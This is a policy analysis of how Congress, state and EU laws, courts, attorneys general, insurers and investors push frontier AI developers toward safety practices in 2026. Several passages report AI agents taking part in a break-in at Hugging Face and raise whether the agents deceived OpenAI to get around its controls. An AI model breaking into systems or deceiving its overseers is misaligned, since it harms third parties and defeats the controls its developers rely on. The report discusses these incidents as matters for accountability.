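A congressional committee can hold a hearing without the president's signature. The majority party also controls subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over documents. Democrats gain that power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

Until then they can do little more than make requests. On 10 August a group of House members wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for details of their models' break-ins. Neither had responded publicly when MeriTalk published *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. On 29 October Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. None of the five appears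 to have answered publicly, though they may have done so privately. Two days later, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and keep its pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

A hearing at New York's city council on 5 October suggests that the power to compel attendance makes a difference. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) that Meta had agreed to attend, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even though the council had subpoenaed it. Congress can also have difficulty enforcing a subpoena. It can hold a company in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute,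 and a civil lawsuit takes time.

Hearings can help safety staff because companies need people who can answer the questions. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team to New York, while the other three companies sent policy officials. The National Law Review advises companies to catalogue their safety incidents and check that their public statements match their internal records. Much of that information would have to come from safety staff, so executives about to testify under oath have good reason to listen to them.

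Under the same advice, companies would review which documents they keep and which they can withhold from investigators as legally privileged. A cautious company might respond by putting a lawyer in every safety meeting. Employees who expect a subpoena may also put fewer objections in writing. Safety staff could then have more access to executives but leave less evidence of what they said.

The threat of oversight comes from both parties. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats announced that Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, had joined its senior Democrat in asking OpenAI for a briefing. But committees have limited time, and most of the promises of investigation that Hendrix and Jackson recorded in the last week of November concerned Nvidia, whose chief executive had admitted to an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues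 report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep their own jurisdictions.

### What failed privacy bills taught technology firms

Technology companies have heard for more than 25 years that Congress might pass a general privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved one 53 to 2, but it never reached the House floor. California Democrats objected that it would override their state's law, and Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she and the Republican chair of a House committee produced another draft. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the House committee cancelled its vote.

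A company that prepared for the 2022 bill spent money on a law that never passed, and a competitor that ignored it lost nothing. After a few such episodes, executives reasonably stop treating a committee vote as a sign that a law is near. Internal advocates also lose credibility. A privacy officer who warned about the bill in 2022 would have been less persuasive when she gave the same warning in 2024, even if she judged the odds well both times.

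AI safety bills face the same dispute over state laws, and Cantwell will again be among those trying to settle it. But Congress's past failures to legislate can make companies too confident. TikTok had survived years of threats when the House passed a bill against it in March 2024. Congress then attached a version of the bill to a foreign-aid package, which became law six weeks after the House vote.

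### What a developer's lawyer could conclude

A lawyer advising an AI company might guess that a serious safety bill has a 50 percent chance of passing both houses before 2029, and that Trump would have a 20 percent chance of signing it if it passed. That gives a 10 percent chance of a law, before allowing for weak enforcement. She could reasonably advise the company not to give up a profitable release to prevent such a law. She should be much more confident that Congress will ask for documents and testimony, and she would want the company's incident records in order before January.

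She could also recommend preparations that are cheap or that state laws require anyway. WilmerHale advises building compliance around elements the proposals share, such as risk assessments and incident reporting, and estimating costs before a bill passes. Law firms earn money from such work and so have some reason to encourage it, but the advice makes sense for a company that would need most of these measures even without a federal law.

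Spending that would make little sense without a federal law would suggest that a company expects one. Examples are building the shutdown system in Lieu's bill or paying for audits that go beyond the company's existing promises. Hiring Democratic lobbyists would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the company takes the new majority seriously. The timing of a change could also point to the law. If a developer expanded its testing team soon after Trump said he would sign a bill, in a month without a new incident or hearing, the prospect of the law would be the most likely reason.

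Nvidia's recent behaviour is close to a clear example of a company regulating itself because it feared a federal law. In November, while Congress considered tighter chip controls, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. This requirement is a real burden on its customers and resembles what legislators wanted. But Nvidia's chief executive was also about to testify, and the Commerce Department had just tightened its own rules, so we can't tell whether the company was responding to the threat of a law or to one of these other pressures.

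## Minimum rules in force compared with rules still pending

While Congress debated bills, three American states and the European Union enacted minimum rules for frontier AI developers, which set the least a company must legally do. These rules make it possible to ask whether companies respond more to a law that already binds them or to one they might still prevent.

### The case for each

While a rule is pending, a company can benefit from doing more than it has to, if the extra effort makes the law less likely. Once the law has passed, the company needs to do only what the law requires. A pending rule is also vague, so a company that doesn't know what would satisfy legislators may do extra to be safe. With a finished statute, lawyers can look for the cheapest way to comply.

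A pending law can also matter more than an existing one because it is harsher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught breaking an existing law and would be fined $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000, less than an engineer's salary. If a stricter bill would cost the company $1 billion, and good behaviour would make the bill one percentage point less likely to pass, then good behaviour is worth $10 million to the company, even if the bill would probably fail anyway.

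The main advantage of an enacted rule is that it binds competitors. The Transformer opinion article *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argues that developers feel pressure to skip safety steps when their rivals do, and that New York has already removed such pressure in cybersecurity by setting minimum standards. An enacted rule also stays in force when politicians lose interest, and a company can't resign from it the way the advertising networks resigned from their privacy initiative.

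But a legal minimum can become a maximum if companies cut their safety work back to what the law requires, or if a national law stops states from requiring more.

### What the laws require

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
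| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, send the state risk summaries | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with a state oversight office | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with independent audits | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |

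SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these large developers must review their frameworks every year and, every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

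New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, but *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that differences remain. Illinois went further with a law that Dunne (2026) describes as the only one in the United States that requires AI developers to undergo independent audits. Dunne also says the three state laws appear to be coordinated. The version Illinois legislators passed also shortened the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

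California's 2026 laws on independent auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the supply of audits. AB 1405 began as a bill to require AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify developers that volunteered.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A developer that chooses not to sign must still meet the Act's duties. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. The same developer would be fined at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

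### Frameworks before and after SB 53

A developer that has a safety framework in 2026 might have had one without the law. In findings quoted in the dataset paper *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The timing of new documents is better evidence of the law's effect than the existence of a framework.

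Several documents appeared in December 2025, after the law was signed but before it took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and related documents. Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is dated 4 December, and the first version of its separate Frontier Compliance Framework is dated 19 December. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name close to the statute's term. Zhu counted nine material changes in the new xAI document, only one of which weakened a commitment.

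The legal deadline best explains this cluster. Political pressure was in the opposite direction, since Trump had signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December. The xAI case is especially informative because the company had missed its own deadline for a voluntary framework earlier that year.

It is much less clear that the law improved the frameworks' content. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each became stronger or weaker. He also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

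| Measure | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
| Share of all material changes that the developer's account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this duty had made revisions easier to follow, the second figure should have fallen. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused either change. The second row is based on three revisions before 2026 and five afterwards, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. One of the later revisions came from Naver, a South Korean company to which SB 53 may not apply. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so small differences between the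 percentages mean little.

Still, Zhu gives a plausible reason for the lack of improvement, which is that a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

In a later revision, in June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. One change replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published justification for the changes but may have missed one. Whether SB 53 required a justification depends on what counts as a "material modification", which the statute doesn't define.

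### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's change log cites the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which makes the influence of legislation unusually easy to trace. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities tracked | Weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
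| Models screened | Any model expected to reach the frontier, or trained with over 10^26 operations | Models that EU, California or New York law covers, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| In-depth tests repeated | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risks |
| Framework reviewed | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Revisions published | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days if material |

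Both added dangers are on the EU code's list of systemic risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, three months before the EU published the final code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September, Microsoft did so in February 2026, and Anthropic introduced preliminary risk levels for it in its compliance framework in March. Microsoft names the code as a reason for its revision, though the companies could also have been reacting to new research on persuasion. So far Microsoft has not set the level at which either danger would require further safeguards, so its additions may not yet affect a release.

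Microsoft's longer gap between reviews is the clearest example of a company cutting back to a legal minimum. SB 53 and the EU code both require a review once a year, and Microsoft wrote in its log that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". It cited industry standards, rather than regulation, as the reason for changing its in-depth testing, and it still screens models at least every six months.

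Microsoft's new screening rule reaches smaller models than its old one, because the EU Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to screen every model that its teams expect to reach the frontier, regardless of how much computing power the model used. The policy also now depends on which laws apply, so it could narrow without being rewritten if Congress displaced the state laws, although EU law would still cover many of the same models.

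Microsoft retained its promise to pause development if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. SB 53 does not require such a promise, and Anthropic dropped its own version in the same month. The legal minimum therefore did not lead Microsoft to drop every commitment that went beyond it.

### A floor that developers set themselves

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself. Because the state can penalise a company for breaking its promises, an ambitious promise is riskier than a modest one, and the safest framework for a lawyer to approve is one the company could hardly fail to follow.

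The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises this design in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy and that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

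Anthropic's two documents suggest how the incentive might work. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy described sample-based audits of its security controls and broad tests by well-known outside experts. After the company revised that policy in 2026, Zhu found the corresponding passage in the compliance framework, which says more generally that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is easier to satisfy, but it appears in the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic had other reasons to loosen its policy, so the law may not have caused this change.

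Defenders of SB 53 don't see it as final. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies choose their methods because they hold most of the expertise, but gives the government ways to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

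This argument depends on legislators being able to raise the minimum later. Illinois did so by adding audits nine months after California's governor signed SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Federal preemption could stop this process. Brad Carson objects to the federal draft for that reason, as does Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company that already complies with state law therefore still has reason to care about pending legislation, which could reduce its duties or add to them.

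So far, enacted rules seem better at getting reluctant developers to publish something by a deadline than at getting willing developers to do more. Pending rules have produced stricter promises, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in September 2026, but these also followed a summer of break-ins. The two kinds of rule are hard to compare because no developer faced only one. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic was preparing for SB 53, already had duties under EU law and knew that Congress might override the states.

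The laws are also very new. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess their effects, and the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until that August.

### Incident reports and audits

The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, may have fallen outside California's reporting rules. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. It could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but a company with a less visible victim might not have. Singer and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

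Developers report incidents to the state confidentially. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, which should be the first official account of how companies use the system. A year-on-year rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because models could have become more dangerous or companies could have become more willing to report.

It will be useful to compare audit practice before and after the Illinois requirement begins. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described public reporting on outside assessments as inconsistent and, by some analyses, declining in quality. Developers often mentioned outside evaluators without explaining their methods. The White House accord calls for its signatories to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, more than a year before Illinois requires audits. If they do, the Illinois law will not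 be the only possible explanation for their audits. A better test of the law's influence would be whether developers that never signed the accord also hire auditors before 2028.

Safety hiring is harder to compare because none of the three state laws sets a minimum number of safety staff. A company can meet a new reporting duty by giving existing employees more work.

### What the laws give safety staff

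An employee who objects to a release can now argue that the release would break a framework the company must legally follow. This argument helps only if the framework is specific. "We promised to test this model before using it internally" is a much stronger objection than "we promised to manage risk appropriately".

The EU code goes further on the team's position inside the company. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risks at every level, and to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The head of a team like OpenAI's Superalignment group, which reportedly never received the chips it was promised, could cite that commitment in a budget dispute. But the code doesn't specify how much computing power is enough, so an executive could reply that the team already had what it needed.

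California's whistleblower rules give some employees a personal right to sue. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for its conduct. Courts can also award attorneys' fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, so a warning can reach the board even if a manager would have stopped it.

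SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had limited who qualified. A researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, might not qualify. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous release may not be illegal. SB 53 protects safety staff who report even legal conduct by the company, if they reasonably believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

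Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, which this part of the law would probably not protect. His earlier internal warnings about monitorability might be covered if the danger was serious enough and he met the law's other conditions. OpenAI denies retaliation, so a court would have to decide why it dismissed him.

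There is no public data yet on how often employees have used these rights. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees. A low number would be ambiguous, because employees may have seen little to report, resolved their concerns internally or doubted that the law covered them.

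## Courts, insurers, investors and foreign regulators

An AI developer that expects no new federal law can still face a jury, a state attorney general or a foreign regulator. These pressures, many of which rest on existing laws, could partly substitute for a credible threat of legislation if they come early enough.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm it has already caused, which gives the company a reason to prevent further harm. That reason is stronger if a chatbot counts as a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. Technology companies therefore prefer to call their creations services, as Futurism notes.

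The first prominent case was Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Google was involved through a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

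In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage. That ruling is narrower than the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests.

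No jury or appeals court tested the ruling. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements had still not been finalized or paid.

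Raine v. OpenAI is still in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company could block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

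In February 2026 a California court grouped the case with similar ones as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group began with 12 suits and had 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team only in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported, so a verdict may be far off.

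Both companies changed their products while these cases were under way.

| Date | Event in or around the cases | Product change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Garcia and other parents sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces safety features for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI outlines safeguards it wants to improve, on the same day |
| September 2025 | Garcia testifies before Congress | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
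| October 2025 | Senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI starts estimating which ChatGPT users are minors |
| February 2026 | A court groups the suits against OpenAI | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model in many of the suits, from ChatGPT |

The earliest changes are the best evidence that lawsuits prompt companies to act. Character.AI introduced its first teen features after two suits, as CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* notes, and OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. Publicity could also explain both, since the deaths would have been news even without a lawsuit.

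The causes of the later changes are harder to separate. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots. Character.AI announced its limit on minors a day after two senators introduced their bill. This looks like an attempt to forestall legislation, although the company probably started work on such a large change earlier. OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing GPT-4o, because by its own count only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

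Lawsuits can also create a threat of legislation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the cases prompted California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety. If so, the courts deserve some credit for the changes the bills brought about.

#### When the company can't pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $50 billion and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company four times its own expected loss.

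Character.AI's failure shows that the problem can arise with much smaller harms. Lawsuits were only one cause of the failure, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing power and staff, according to F-NEWS. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and certain other assets. The families may now have to wait alongside the company's other creditors, although Google can still be held to its own obligations.

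### How lawsuits affect safety staff

Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, including safety evaluations and messages about known risks. National Law Review advises that a company with a record of thorough testing will be in a much better position than one without. A safety researcher can use that advice to ask for more time before a launch, because skipping a test would leave a gap in the record that a jury might see.

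The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, depend on this kind of record. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

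Some plaintiffs go further and allege that the public relations and policy team overruled the safety team. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as calling it "absolutely false" that the head of the public relations and policy team took part in the original decision. He also denied that political or public-relations considerations influenced it. OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for alerting the police.

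The plaintiffs say that safety staff objected and were overruled. If OpenAI is right that it applied its rule, then either the rule was too strict or nobody could have predicted the attack. Whichever account is correct, an executive who rejects a similar recommendation in future will know that a court may ask why. That should strengthen the reviewers' position, unless the company responds by telling them to stop putting recommendations in writing.

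OpenAI asked a federal judge in November 2026 to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, called ChatGPT a "dynamic" online service, and said it had no duty to warn anyone, because that duty applies to licensed psychotherapists. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes a similar argument in Florida, where OpenAI faces suits over another shooting. A ruling for OpenAI on the duty to warn would weaken the reviewers' legal argument, even if executives still feared the publicity.

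Lawsuits can also discourage openness. In a case over the death of a woman with epilepsy, her parents' lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less weight to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers could make this comparison because OpenAI had published the rules. A cautious competitor might publish less, or publish vaguer rules.

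### Broken promises as deception

The FTC could treat a broken safety commitment as deception, as it has done with broken privacy promises. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice.

The last part of the test is the hardest to meet. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers may well rely on that claim when deciding whether to let a child use it. But few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to pause training above some threshold of danger. A developer can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, so the ban on deception can make a company honest about its safety commitments without requiring it to keep them in place.

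An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation is not an accusation, and there is no clear evidence yet that this one has changed how any company tests or releases its models. But like a congressional hearing, it gives executives a reason to listen to safety staff.

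State attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, have gone further. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

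OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was such a pledge, and the researchers had no obvious way to enforce it. The states' suits came too late to help that team, but a future head of safety who receives a similar promise can warn executives that breaking it might lead to a lawsuit. Executives may respond to that risk by promising less.

The states suing OpenAI also cite its own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in against it, and Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The Iowa claim comes closest to the risks that frontier safety frameworks cover, since most of the other claims concern children, medical advice and violence.

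### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two other attorneys general, those of California and Delaware, had more leverage and used it earlier. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn the business the non-profit controlled into a more conventional company. The two attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the change. A delay would have been costly because part of a large investment by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

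In September 2025, soon after the Raines sued, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and made safety part of their review. They let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, on conditions that included these:

- The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
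- The non-profit's safety and security committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information.

In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay releases, but it could have taken that power away. OpenAI has now confirmed the power in writing to public officials, and it must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. This is the clearest recorded case in AI of public authority strengthening an internal body. The committee's right to go beyond OpenAI's thresholds is especially useful to safety staff, because a researcher who thinks a threshold is wrong can ask the committee to stop a model that passed it.

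The committee still consists of part-time directors who depend on employees to tell them what is wrong. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's pauses in 2026 or in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a quiet committee is influential or passive, as they would with a safety team that has never delayed a launch.

The states never had this opportunity with other developers, because Anthropic has always been a company rather than a charity, and Google and Meta have ordinary shareholders. The officials lost their strongest leverage over OpenAI when they let the restructuring go ahead, although they can still enforce the conditions.

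### Insurers

Insurance can reward precautions before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for liability cover, but only $6 million if outsiders test its models. If the tests cost $3 million, the developer saves $1 million by paying for them, and its safety staff have a financial argument for testing that doesn't depend on politics. Insurers that cover cyberattacks have used this kind of leverage to require customers to adopt multi-factor authentication.

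The insurer has to know how much the tests reduce the risk. For house fires, it can estimate risk reduction from long records of past losses, but AI developers have short records and change their products every few months. One faulty model can also harm thousands of customers at once, so the insurer can't rely on most of them avoiding losses in any given year.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

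These exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, but they can also affect the developer. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient wins $20 million, and the clinic's policy no longer covers the claim. If the clinic's contract with the developer makes the developer pay, the developer has more reason to improve the model. If the contract caps the developer's share, as software contracts often do, the clinic must pay the rest. If the clinic has only $2 million, the patient would go mostly uncompensated, and the developer would have little reason to change anything.

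Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Both amounts are small compared with the damages the company could face. A developer that pays its own losses, and can afford to, has more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays. But it has no insurer checking its precautions.

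There is little evidence so far that premiums have changed how a frontier developer tests or releases its models. Some specialist insurers have started to offer AI cover after assessing a customer's system, which is closer to how insurance is supposed to work. Their policies suit a faulty AI customer-service agent better than a catastrophe, which no private insurer could afford to cover in full.

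### Investors

Shareholders lose money when a company has to pay damages or withdraw a product, so they have a reason to ask about safety. They can withhold further investment, vote on proposals at annual meetings or sue a company that hid a serious risk.

Shareholder votes have produced limited results. In 2024 proposals for more disclosure about AI won about 38 percent of the vote at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix, which was high for such proposals but not enough to pass. At Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders control most of the votes. Companies could also keep proposals off the ballot more easily for their 2026 meetings. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, announced that it would stop ruling on most requests from companies to exclude proposals that season.

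OpenAI and Anthropic are still private, so outsiders can't put proposals to a shareholder vote. Press reports have described plans to list shares in both companies, though these may change. A listing would require a prospectus that describes the main risks, and investors can sue over misleading omissions. The lawyers drafting it would have to ask safety staff about incidents and unsolved problems, which could give those staff a real gain in access. The disclosure itself might change little, because a company can warn that its models may cause harm and still release them on schedule. AI risk disclosures are already common. According to the Conference Board, a business research group, 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023.

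Investors may also leave before the costs arrive. Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023. Its early investors exited at a profit through a licensing deal with Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. They had financed the product during the period her case concerned, but they lost little when the company later went bankrupt.

Market pressure can also work against safety. AI-related shares fell after the September calls for slower development, so an internal advocate who proposes a delay cannot easily argue to the finance department that the market will reward it.

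### Foreign regulators

In August 2026, when the AI Act's duties on the most capable models became enforceable, the European Commission sent AI developers requests for information. The Act lets the Commission fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer and ultimately order it to restrict or recall a model. A request does not itself change a model, but the company will probably need its safety staff to answer it.

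Australia's parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI has less force than the Australian regulator that obtained Twitter's staffing figures, which had a legal power to demand them. A parliamentary committee can question the company in public and recommend a law, but it can't fine anyone or stop a release, and it would struggle to compel an executive who stays in California. The inquiry's influence will depend more on whether the government acts on its findings.

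Companies often limit a change to the country that demands it. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there for about a month. OpenAI then added an age check for new Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. It also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, although it may already have planned that feature.

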